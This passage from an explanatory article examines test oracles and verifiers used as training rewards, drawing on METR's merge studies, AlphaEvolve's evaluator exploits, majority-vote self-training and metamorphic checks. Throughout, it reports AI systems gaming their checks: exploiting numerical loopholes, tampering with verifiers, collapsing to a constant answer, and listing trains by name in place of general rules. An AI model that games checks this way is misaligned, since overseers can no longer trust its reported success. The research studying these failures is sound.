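A formal statement can be far harder to prove than the program it describes is to write. Two CLEVER problems depended on conjectures that were open at the time of the audit. One concerns the Collatz sequence, in which each even number is halved and each odd number is tripled and increased by 1. A programmer can write code that lists this sequence in a few minutes, but proving that the code finishes for every starting number requires proving that every such sequence reaches 1. The other concerns prime Fibonacci numbers. A program that finds the nth one finishes for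 every n only if there are infinitely many of them. An agent might therefore have failed these problems even if it wrote the program that the description asked for.

### Instructions that a program can check

Developers also use exact checks on ordinary text. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes two widely used benchmarks. IFEval has about 540 instructions with 25 types of constraint, such as a required format, length or use of capital letters. IFBench has 58 types, each with a function that verifies it.

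Suppose a user asks for job interview advice in under 100 words, with the word "prepare" at least three times. A program can check both constraints exactly, but it will also accept "prepare prepare prepare", because neither constraint requires any advice. The score on these constraints can therefore rise whether the rest of the answer gets better, gets worse or stays the same, so the rest must be judged separately.

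*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench and studied RLVR on such constraints, found that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and struggle with new ones. This is a failure on the property that the programs check. The study covers only constraints that a program can verify, and acknowledges that many constraints in real requests can't easily be verified and that its own can seem contrived. The learned checks of user intent mentioned earlier are one way to cover the parts of an answer that programs don't check. Benchmarks can use learned judgments too. FollowBench uses a language model as its evaluator because it also includes style and content constraints, which code can't check.

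### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

Developers expect a code change to pass tests, but they also expect documentation, new tests, consistent formatting and code that other people can maintain. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with these other expectations. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks that had taken developers of two large open-source projects 1.3 hours on average. It passed all of the original developers' tests, which it couldn't see, in 38% of its attempts.

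METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand. None was ready to merge into the project, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem found in review | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
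| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Submissions that passed the tests more often had working core functionality, but the other problems were about equally common in passing and failing submissions. METR estimated that the four passing submissions needed an average of 26 more minutes of work each. These figures are rough and come from a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

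A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, followed in March 2026. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed code change.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

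The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently differ in what they require, so their verdicts can't serve as a ground truth either. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before it, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

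Maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could in principle catch. They rejected others that worked but fell short on code quality, which the tests don't assess. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers rejected the additional ones for poor code quality alone, so the share they would merge hardly rose. Across all five models, the adjusted merge rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. METR considers this trend weak evidence because it largely disappears if you count only the leading model at each time.

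The two studies measure how much of what maintainers want is missing from the tests. They don't show that the agents gamed anything. The agents didn't see the tests, and in its first study METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. Unlike human contributors, the agents got no feedback or chance to revise, so METR doesn't conclude that they were unable to write acceptable code. A model trained to pass such tests gets no reward for meeting the requirements they omit, and METR suspects that optimizing for the tests could make reward hacking worse.

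### Exploits in mathematical searches

Scoring programs in mathematics can be as exact as a designer can make them, but a search can still exploit them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to modify the better ones. A fixed program, the evaluator, scores each new version. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding real solutions.

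The first problem they tried asks how much a function f can overlap with shifted copies of itself. It seeks the largest possible value of

min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)².

Mathematicians had already proved that this value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The evaluator approximated the integrals, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. In every run it eventually found a highly irregular function for which the approximation was badly wrong, and got impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with a fixed step size, whose integrals a program can compute exactly. A numerical method evaluates a function at finitely many points, so the irregular function resembles an incorrect program that passes a finite test suite.

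AlphaEvolve also found an exploit that didn't depend on numerical error. The problem was to find the lowest possible triangle density of a large graph for every edge density ρ. Edge density is the share of pairs of vertices that are connected by an edge, and triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are connected. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs, each of which gave a valid point (ρ, triangle density). The evaluator joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area below them, which AlphaEvolve had to minimize. The resulting area was smaller than the true minimum.

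The straight lines caused the fault, because the true curve bulges upward between certain densities and a line between two points on it can pass below it. At ρ = 1/2 the lowest triangle density is 0, and at ρ = 2/3 it is 2/9. Halfway between them, at ρ = 7/12, the line gives 0.111, but the known formula for the minimum gives 0.119, so no graph reaches the value on the line. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

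Georgiev and colleagues corrected the score using a proven inequality. When the edge density rises, the lowest possible triangle density can't fall, and it rises by at most three times as much. Each point therefore gives an upper limit on the rest of the curve, with a horizontal line to its left and a line of slope 3 to its right. In the example, the two points give an upper limit of 0.222 at 7/12. This limit is crude, but it is never below the true curve, and it gets tighter as AlphaEvolve adds points. With the new score, the search converged to the correct solution.

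In other problems, the researchers anticipated exploits. One problem was to find seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch each other. AlphaEvolve could have exploited rounding errors by proposing nearly parallel cylinders that meet extremely far away, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a fixed cube. Another problem was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The researchers divided the error by the square of the shortest side when computing the score, to stop AlphaEvolve from moving corners almost on top of each other.

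Exact scoring worked well where it covered the whole problem. AlphaEvolve searched for ways to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, with each sphere touching the center. The evaluator scored each arrangement by adding up the overlaps between spheres. Once the total was small enough, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 spheres to 593.

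Mathematicians can also use a weak score during a search because they can check the result more carefully afterward. For one problem about polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues scored candidates at a limited number of points around a circle and rechecked the final ones at more points. If a candidate fails such a recheck, the researchers lose only computing time, but in training, a false reward has already changed the model by the time anyone notices it.

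Other AlphaEvolve users report similar experiences. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for a function that ranks the singularities of a geometric object as a procedure simplifies them step by step. In the first few runs, some functions cheated by using information that revealed how far the procedure had gone, such as the number of certain surfaces it had created. A rank based on such a count can change at every step even if the singularity has not become simpler. Some apparently perfect scores came from a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, calls reward hacking a frequent failure. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". A language model checked each setup against a list of known exploits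 and caught common ones before the search began. Users dealt with other exploits by watching a trial run, correcting the objective and starting again.

### Tampering with the check

In all of these cases, the check ran as its designers wrote it, on output that the program actually produced. In tampering, the program instead changes the check or the information it reads, for example by editing a test file or replacing a tool that reports results. Even an oracle that covers every input and every property can fail this way, since its verdict no longer depends on the behavior it was meant to test. A designer can close a gap in coverage by adding the missing property, but preventing tampering means keeping the check and its data where the program can't alter them. Tampering may also develop differently during training. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model can modify its verifier, hacking can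 return after it seems to have stopped. Early attempts fail and the model stops making them, but later attempts succeed, most readily when honest solutions rarely earn a reward.

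## Reference solutions, majority votes and generated tests as oracles

Making a check inaccessible to a program doesn't help if nobody knows the correct output. Elaine Weyuker called programs with unknown correct outputs "non-testable". For example, an engineer simulates the airflow over a new wing because nobody has measured it yet.

Testers can check a non-testable program against a derived oracle, such as a second program, an earlier version, or tests written by a language model. A derived oracle accepts a wrong output whenever it contains the same error as the program.

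### Agreement between programs

Davis and Weyuker proposed the *pseudo-oracle* in 1981. It is a second program for the same task, written independently, for instance by another team or in another programming language. The tester runs both programs on the same input x. If f_1(x) = o_1 and f_2(x) = o_2, the oracle accepts when

o_1 = o_2.

The second program can be slow because it is used only for testing. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) reports that Davis and Weyuker therefore suggested writing it in a high-level language, which takes less effort. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but the tester still has to find out which.

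N-version programming extends this to k programs. They run in parallel on the same input, and the system uses the output that most of them return. Write m(o) for the number of programs that return output o. As an oracle, the vote accepts when

max over o of m(o) ≥ t.

When t = k, all the programs have to agree, and the pseudo-oracle is the case where k = 2. For a majority vote, Barr and colleagues set t to k/2, rounded up. If k is even, this requires only half of the programs to agree, so a strict majority needs one more.

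How much a vote helps depends on whether the programs make the same errors. Suppose three programs answer yes or no, and each is wrong on 1% of inputs. The table gives the expected number of wrong answers the oracle accepts per million inputs.

| Errors of the three programs | Majority vote | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 298 | 1 |
| Half shared by all three, the rest independent | 5,075 | 5,000 |
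| All shared | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A single program would give 10,000 wrong answers. A majority vote removes 97% of them if the errors are independent, but only about half if half of the errors are shared. Requiring full agreement hardly helps with shared errors. Votes can also produce false rejects, because correct programs are sometimes outnumbered, as Patel and Hierons note.

### Do independently written programs fail independently?

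Engineers once relied heavily on the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. A common argument for writing two versions of safety-critical software was that they were unlikely to contain the same fault, so testers could run huge numbers of tests and compare the outputs without working out the correct ones. Two early experiments counted an output as correct if both versions agreed, so they could have missed shared errors.

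*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of this assumption. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

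Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Two inputs each made eight programs fail.

The shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Some checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggest that tests and compilers may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, in which case the faults left in a well-tested program are more likely to be shared. They limit their conclusion to this one application and claim only that voting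 may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In the most common fault, a program computed the circle through three points when it needed the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages didn't prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

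Majority voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. However, one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of the single-program total, and without it the single-program mean would have been about 173. The groups that failed at all failed on about 416 inputs on average, so voting mostly removed errors peculiar to one program and left the shared ones.

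A developer could train a model by rewarding it whenever its output agrees with that of a second program, the reference. The model would then earn reward for reproducing the reference's errors and lose reward for correcting them. A fixed reference limits the damage because the model can't change which of the reference's outputs are wrong, but that limit disappears when the model's own answers serve as the reference.

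### Majority votes as rewards

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a language model on questions without known answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. A program then gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it and 0 to the rest.

This reward isn't exact in the sense defined earlier, even though a simple program compares final answers, as in RLVR. The reference answer comes from a learned model and depends on random samples, so the same answer can earn 1 in one group and 0 in another.

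Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy on GPQA's science questions fell slightly. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 percentage points from the same kind of reward over 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

Surprisingly, rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer works even when that answer is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers were correct. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the rewards were still right because the model's wrong answers were scattered. A wrong answer that differs from a wrong majority answer correctly gets a reward of 0.

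This figure can be high even when every rewarded answer is wrong. Suppose 5 of 32 answers agree on a wrong result and the other 27 are wrong in various ways. Then 27 of the 32 rewards (84%) are right, because those answers are wrong and earn nothing, but the 5 answers that earn a reward are also wrong. Training on such a question makes a wrong answer more likely. Something else has to explain why the model improves overall.

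Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how combining questions during training reduces the effect of wrong labels. Each training step adds up the parameter changes from many questions and applies the sum to one set of parameters. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the errors from wrong labels are unrelated, their sum over B questions grows in proportion to √B, while the changes that correct labels share grow in proportion to B. The relative size of the error therefore falls as 1/√B, so making the batch four times as large halves it.

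They tested this by comparing the updates that majority votes and correct labels would produce on the same answers. After correction for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction on all five models, within the margin of error. They then deliberately flipped some of the correct labels. Flipping up to 30% at random didn't change the update's direction. But when they flipped 20% using a single rule based on answer length, the cosine between the corrupted and correct updates fell from 1 to 0.29. At about 30% it was negative, so the model would have moved away from correct answers.

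This fits the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, in which wrong answers spread more readily when the verifier accepted the same one on every problem. In both studies, shared errors did more harm than a similar number of unrelated errors.

Training with correct labels still worked better than training with majority votes. Wilson and colleagues measured how often the most common of 64 answers was right on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. After 20 training steps, this had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes and to 84.5% with correct labels. They warn that small errors can accumulate, so matching updates at each step don't guarantee the same result over a whole run.

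### When the model learns to agree with itself

Longer training runs have produced clear reward hacking. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two answers by Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions with majority-vote rewards. One question was about preparing a sugar solution and the other was about the maximum speed of a wheel. Both times, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning, then gave 0 as its final answer. It had learned to answer 0 regardless of the question, so all its samples agreed and earned full reward.

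With many samples, the average majority-vote reward on a question is about equal to the probability of the model's most common answer. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer, whether right or wrong. A majority vote will therefore accept any wrong answer the model settles on, whereas an ordinary verifier falsely accepts only certain ones. Answering 0 is especially easy to learn because it works on every question. Once all the samples agree, they receive the same reward, so the group-based training formula gives no signal to change the answer.

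*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) observed the same pattern with extended training, when the self-assigned reward suddenly rose to its maximum while accuracy on held-out questions collapsed. On one mathematics dataset this happened after more than two passes through the data. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's answers to AIME problems converged much faster under majority votes than under correct labels, without a matching gain in accuracy. These results contradict, as a general claim, Zuo and colleagues' earlier statement that deriving the reward from the model itself mitigates reward hacking.

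The gains from majority-vote training came from models that were already accurate enough for their votes to be useful. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. It also describes how training can reinforce a wrong majority answer, because rewarding the answer makes it more common and so more likely to win the next vote.

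Drawing more samples prevents only some wrong majority votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. The model's most probable answer may be correct but lose by chance in a small sample, and a larger sample makes this less likely. If the most probable answer is itself wrong, a larger sample makes a wrong vote more likely.

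### Earlier versions as oracles

A *regression oracle* uses an earlier version of a program to define correct output. Developers use one to check whether a change has broken anything. The tool Orstra, for example, records a program's internal states while its existing tests run and turns them into assertions that the next version must satisfy.

Whether the old verdicts remain valid depends on the change. Write D_i for the oracle for version i, and α for some tested behavior. Barr and colleagues distinguish three cases:

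- If developers fix a fault, the requirements stay the same, so D_i still applies.
- If they add a feature, D_i needs additional verdicts for the new behavior.
- If the requirements change, D_{i+1}(α) ≠ D_i(α) for at least one α, and the new verdict has to replace the old one.

Suppose a shop's software adds 20% tax to a price, and the rate then rises to 22%. For a price of 100, the old version returns 120, but the correct answer is now 122. A test that compares the new version's output with the old version's will accept 120 and reject 122. A model trained against this test can earn full reward by leaving the program unchanged.

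Even when the requirements stay the same, comparing a program with its old version cannot detect faults that both versions contain. In SWE-bench, for example, an empty patch passes all the regression tests because the old code passes them, so only the tests written for the issue can reject it.

### Where a generated test gets its authority

Language models now write many of the tests that developers use. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies of oracles that a language model writes or provides. It sorts the oracles by source of authority, meaning what someone would cite to defend a verdict.

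The running example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A leap year is divisible by 4, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. A test might check that the function returns "false" for 1900. A model could take that expected output from the documentation, another program or its own memory, and the test would look the same whichever source it used.

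The table lists their seven sources, how many studies mainly rely on each, and the false accepts that result from what each source can't rule out.

| Source of authority | Studies | False accepts that an optimizer could collect |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the intended behavior | 35 | Errors on anything the description omits or gets wrong |
| The current code or its existing tests | 17 | Faults already in the code |
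| The model's own knowledge | 17 | Errors that match the model's misconceptions |
| Criteria that a person supplies for the occasion | 7 | Errors on anything the criteria omit |
| Another implementation | 5 | Errors that both programs share |
| An earlier version | 2 | Old faults, and old behavior that should have changed |
| General signs of failure, such as a crash | 0 | Wrong outputs that show no such sign |

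Tests derived from the current code are the riskiest to use as a reward for fixing it. Suppose the leap-year function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. A model that reads this code can see that it returns "true" for 1900 and write a test that expects "true". That test will catch a later accidental change, but it passes the faulty code and will fail once someone corrects the function.

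Filtering generated tests, a common safeguard, can introduce the same problem. Many of the reviewed studies run the tests and discard those that fail to compile or that reject behavior known to be correct. This works if the code used for filtering is correct, as a gold patch usually is. But if a developer filters against the faulty leap-year function, a correct test that expects "false" for 1900 fails and is discarded, while the wrong test that expects "true" passes and is kept. The remaining tests then depend on the current code, even if the model wrote them from the documentation.

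People don't reliably catch such errors by reading the results. Before language models, the tool Daikon inferred likely invariants from a program's executions, and people could then remove the wrong ones. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which people misclassified half of the incorrect invariants.

Another way to generate an oracle is N-version programming with one model, which writes several implementations, and the output they agree on is treated as correct. Mughal and Bilal consider this less independent than comparing existing programs, which they consider less independent than comparing against a separately developed reference. Their ranking is conceptual, and they didn't measure error rates. The experiment by Ron and colleagues gives some reason for caution, since even programs from different companies' models shared faults.

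Of the 83 reviewed studies, 38 mention weak or missing assertions as a problem and 11 mention tests that reject correct behavior, though these counts may not reflect how often each problem occurs. Fifty-two studies compared their oracles with a known oracle, but a generated test can closely resemble a good one and still miss an important fault. Only 13 checked whether their oracles catch deliberately inserted faults.

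If the same model writes both the program and its tests, one misreading of the task can make both wrong in the same way. If the developer also trains the model by rewarding it for passing those tests, it can earn reward by writing tests that any program passes.

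## Metamorphic relations as tests and as rewards

A second program, an earlier version or a generated test can supply an expected output, but that output may be wrong. Testers can also work without an expected output by running the program on several related inputs and checking whether the outputs relate to each other as correct outputs would. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed this as a way to learn more from tests that had found no error, which testers usually don't examine further.

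One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points, x and y, in a network. In a large network, it is hard to tell whether a path is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest path from y to x must be as long as the one from x to y. If the shortest path passes through a point v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the distance from x to y. A program that breaks either rule is wrong, even if nobody knows the true distance.

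In another example, a faulty program correctly solves three linear equations, so substituting the solution back into them doesn't reveal the fault. Swapping two of the equations shouldn't change the solution, but after the swap the program reports that no solution exists.

Testers now call the original input the *source* case and the new input the *follow-up* case, and the connection that must hold is a *metamorphic relation*. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication for a program p:

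R_in(x_1, …, x_n) ⇒ R_out(p(x_1), …, p(x_n))

If the inputs satisfy R_in, the outputs must satisfy R_out. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general definition, in which the follow-up input can depend on the source output, as the point v does in the network example.

### Necessary but seldom sufficient

If the correct function satisfies a relation on all inputs, a program that violates the relation must give a wrong output on at least one of the inputs involved, although the violation doesn't show which. Satisfying the relation is therefore necessary for correctness. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement learning policies, points out that it is seldom sufficient. A program that returns 0 for every distance satisfies both network relations, and so does one that finds the path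 with the fewest links and returns the number of links as the distance. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a valid relation is a complete oracle but usually an unsound one.

Testing with metamorphic relations requires no expected outputs, so every run can use new inputs. A lookup table built from earlier inputs will then fail, though it could pass a fixed test suite. But a wrong program that satisfies the relation on every input will pass no matter how many the tester tries.

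### Narrowing down the exponential function

Suppose a program p is meant to compute e^x. The table adds one check at a time, and we assume the tester could apply each check to all real numbers.

| Check | Wrong functions that still pass |
|---|---|
| p(x) · p(−x) = 1 | The constant 1, 2^x, e^(x³) and many others |
| Also p(1) = e | e^(x³) and many others |
| Also p(a + b) = p(a) · p(b) | No continuous function |

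A function can satisfy the first relation with any nonzero outputs for the positive numbers, as long as the output for each −x is the reciprocal of the output for x. The check p(1) = e is an ordinary test with a known output, and it rules out the constant 1 and 2^x. The function e^(x³) passes both checks because (−x)³ = −x³ and 1³ = 1. It fails the third check at a = b = 1, where the left side is e^8 and the right side is e².

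Among continuous functions, only e^x passes all three checks. Adding 1 repeatedly gives p(n) = e^n for every positive whole number n. Multiplying p(1/n) by itself n times must give p(1) = e. Since p(1/n) is the square of p(1/(2n)), it can't be negative, so it equals e^(1/n). The same reasoning gives p(m/n) = e^(m/n) for every positive fraction m/n, and the first relation extends this to negative fractions. Fractions come arbitrarily close to every real number, so a continuous p must equal e^x everywhere.

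When a program must pass every check, a new check helps only if it rejects wrong programs that the other checks accept. The third check alone accepts 2^x and the constants 0 and 1, and p(1) = e alone accepts any function with the right value at 1, but together they accept only e^x. The first relation is then redundant, because setting a = 1 and b = 0 in the third check gives p(0) = 1, and setting a = x and b = −x then gives p(x) · p(−x) = 1.

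Adding relations does not help exclude a wrong program that satisfies all of them. It also causes no false rejections if every correct program satisfies them. In real software, rounding can make p(x) · p(−x) differ slightly from 1 even when the program is correct, so the tester has to allow a small tolerance, which also lets small errors through.

A real test also checks only finitely many points. Consider

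p(x) = e^(x + sin(2πx)).

This function satisfies the first relation everywhere and returns e at x = 1. It satisfies the third whenever a or b is a whole number, so a tester who tries only whole numbers will find nothing wrong. At x = 1/4 it returns about 3.49 instead of 1.28.

Random inputs would expose it quickly. If a program violates a relation on a share δ of the possible pairs, N random pairs all pass with probability (1 − δ)^N. For δ = 1% and N = 500, that is about 0.7%. But passing only limits how often the program is likely to violate the relation, not how often its outputs are wrong. 2^x never violates the third check, so δ is zero, although its outputs are wrong almost everywhere.

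### Errors that relations find and miss in language models

Metamorphic testing suits language models because many questions have several acceptable answers. Zheng and colleagues review 93 studies that use metamorphic relations to look for made-up facts, unfair treatment of different groups, and unreliable code, among other problems. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier should give the same label to "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". A classifier that labels every sentence positive also satisfies this relation.

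To measure how much metamorphic relations miss, Cho and colleagues collected 191 of them from earlier work and applied 36 to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which date from 2023 and 2024. The tasks included answering questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the roughly 560,000 tests consisted of a source input and one or more follow-up inputs. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, with rates from 0% to 80% for individual relations.

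The source inputs came from labeled datasets, so the researchers could also check whether the source answer was right. The table gives the approximate share of all tests.

| | Source answer correct | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation satisfied | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The relations missed nearly three quarters of the wrong source answers, and about a third of the tests that passed had a wrong source answer. Cho and colleagues explain that when a source answer is wrong, the follow-up answers are often wrong in a similar way. In 11% of tests, however, the relation revealed a problem that the label missed, probably an error in a follow-up answer.

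These rates are for single relations. A set would catch more, but how much more depends on how varied the relations are. Many relations in the catalog require the answer to stay the same, for instance when a spelling changes or an irrelevant sentence is added. A model that always gives the same answer satisfies all of these. To catch it, the set needs a relation that requires the answer to change, such as one that adds a negation.

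Relations for ordinary language also produce false rejects. The researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of the rest was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. One automatic misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", so the model may reasonably have failed to understand the question. The relation x² = (−x)² for a squaring program has no such ambiguity. Chance also affects the verdicts. Of the tests that failed once, only 28% failed in all ten runs.

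### Renaming the trains

In April 2026, Helff and colleagues used a metamorphic relation to distinguish general rules from lists of labels in their train puzzles, where the model must state a rule for which trains go east and which go west. The 1,000 puzzles come from SLR-Bench and have 20 levels of difficulty.

An ordinary check of the labels accepts both a rule about red cars and the list "train0 goes east, train1 goes west". Some models made the list look like a rule, for example by writing that a train goes east if it includes one of several cars identified by name.

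Helff and colleagues rename every train and car but leave properties such as color unchanged, then run the model's rule on both versions of the puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of trains by name fails because those names no longer exist. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. Comparing the output with a reference rule would be less reliable because the same rule can be written in many ways. The model doesn't have to answer again, because the program under test is the rule it wrote.

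| Model | Correct on the 250 hardest puzzles | Shortcuts on the 250 hardest | Shortcuts on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |

"Correct" here means that the rule also passed after renaming. Helff and colleagues report a total of 84, although their counts by difficulty add up to 83.

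Shortcuts became much more common as the puzzles got harder, with 40 across all the models in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. This fits the earlier derivation, in which most accepted answers are wrong once a false accept is more likely than a correct answer. On the hardest puzzles, GPT-5-nano found a rule that survived renaming only 3% of the time, and about 96% of the answers that the ordinary check accepted were shortcuts.

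Helff and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may go into finding shortcuts as well as rules. On the hardest 250 puzzles, GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low effort and 59 at high effort. But it also solved many more puzzles properly at high effort, and the number of rules that survived renaming rose from about 20 to 110.

None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR produced any shortcuts. These include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. However, the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and the families also differ in size, training data and how much they reason before answering. GPT-4o wrote about 0.3 million tokens over the whole benchmark, compared with 13.1 million for GPT-5-mini at high effort. Two OLMo-3 models produced no shortcuts despite being trained with RLVR. OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1 32B offer a closer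 comparison because they had the same setup. OLMo-3.1 32B had a longer RLVR phase and produced 13 shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues isolated the effect of the verifier by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each. One copy earned reward if its rule gave the right labels on the original puzzle, and the other if its rule did so on the renamed puzzle. They tracked both scores in both runs, each out of 10.

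With the ordinary check, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept rising while the renamed score leveled off, and the gap was about 3.5 points by the end. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Both verifiers were exact programs, and the runs differed only in what the verifier required.

This is strong evidence that the ordinary check caused the shortcuts in that model, but it comes from one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger models or other kinds of reasoning.

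A small gap also doesn't show that the model learned the intended rules. Renaming changes only the names, so a wrong rule that lists each eastbound train by the colors and lengths of its cars can still pass. Testing the rule on new trains would often show that it is wrong. The renaming must also be unpredictable, because if train0 always became t1, a model could in principle learn to list both names.

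### Relations as training rewards

Other researchers have used metamorphic relations, or close variants, as training objectives, often because they can be checked without knowing the correct answers. Each of the following relations has a simple wrong behavior that satisfies it on every input.

| Relation | Wrong behavior that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases of a question get the same answer | Give one stock answer to every question |
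| Reordering the options doesn't change the choice | Always choose the longest option |
| A new answer agrees with an earlier one | Repeat the earlier answer, right or wrong |
| "Yes" and "no" to the same question get opposite verdicts | Accept "yes" if the question mentions a city, and "no" otherwise |

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) uses the paraphrase relation to train models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model answers several paraphrases of a question, and the reward for each answer is its average similarity to the answers to the other paraphrases. The researchers acknowledge that trivial or wrong answers can maximize this reward. When they have no correct answers to use in the reward, they include a small KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. They also advise against using the training reward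 to choose the penalty's size, because a weaker penalty always allows more agreement.

In their experiments, the reward did not lead to stock answers. A language-model judge rated 78% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers correct on one set of open-ended questions, up from 74% before training. On another set, the figure fell from 61% to 59%. Agreement across paraphrases rose on both sets. The researchers suggest that correct answers recur across paraphrases more reliably than made-up ones, so rewarding agreement favors correct answers as long as the model doesn't settle on a stock answer.

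Combining the relation with a correctness check worked better than using either alone. On short trivia questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave exactly the reference answer 42% of the time before training. This rose to 51.5% with the agreement reward, 54% with a reward for matching the reference, and 60% with both.

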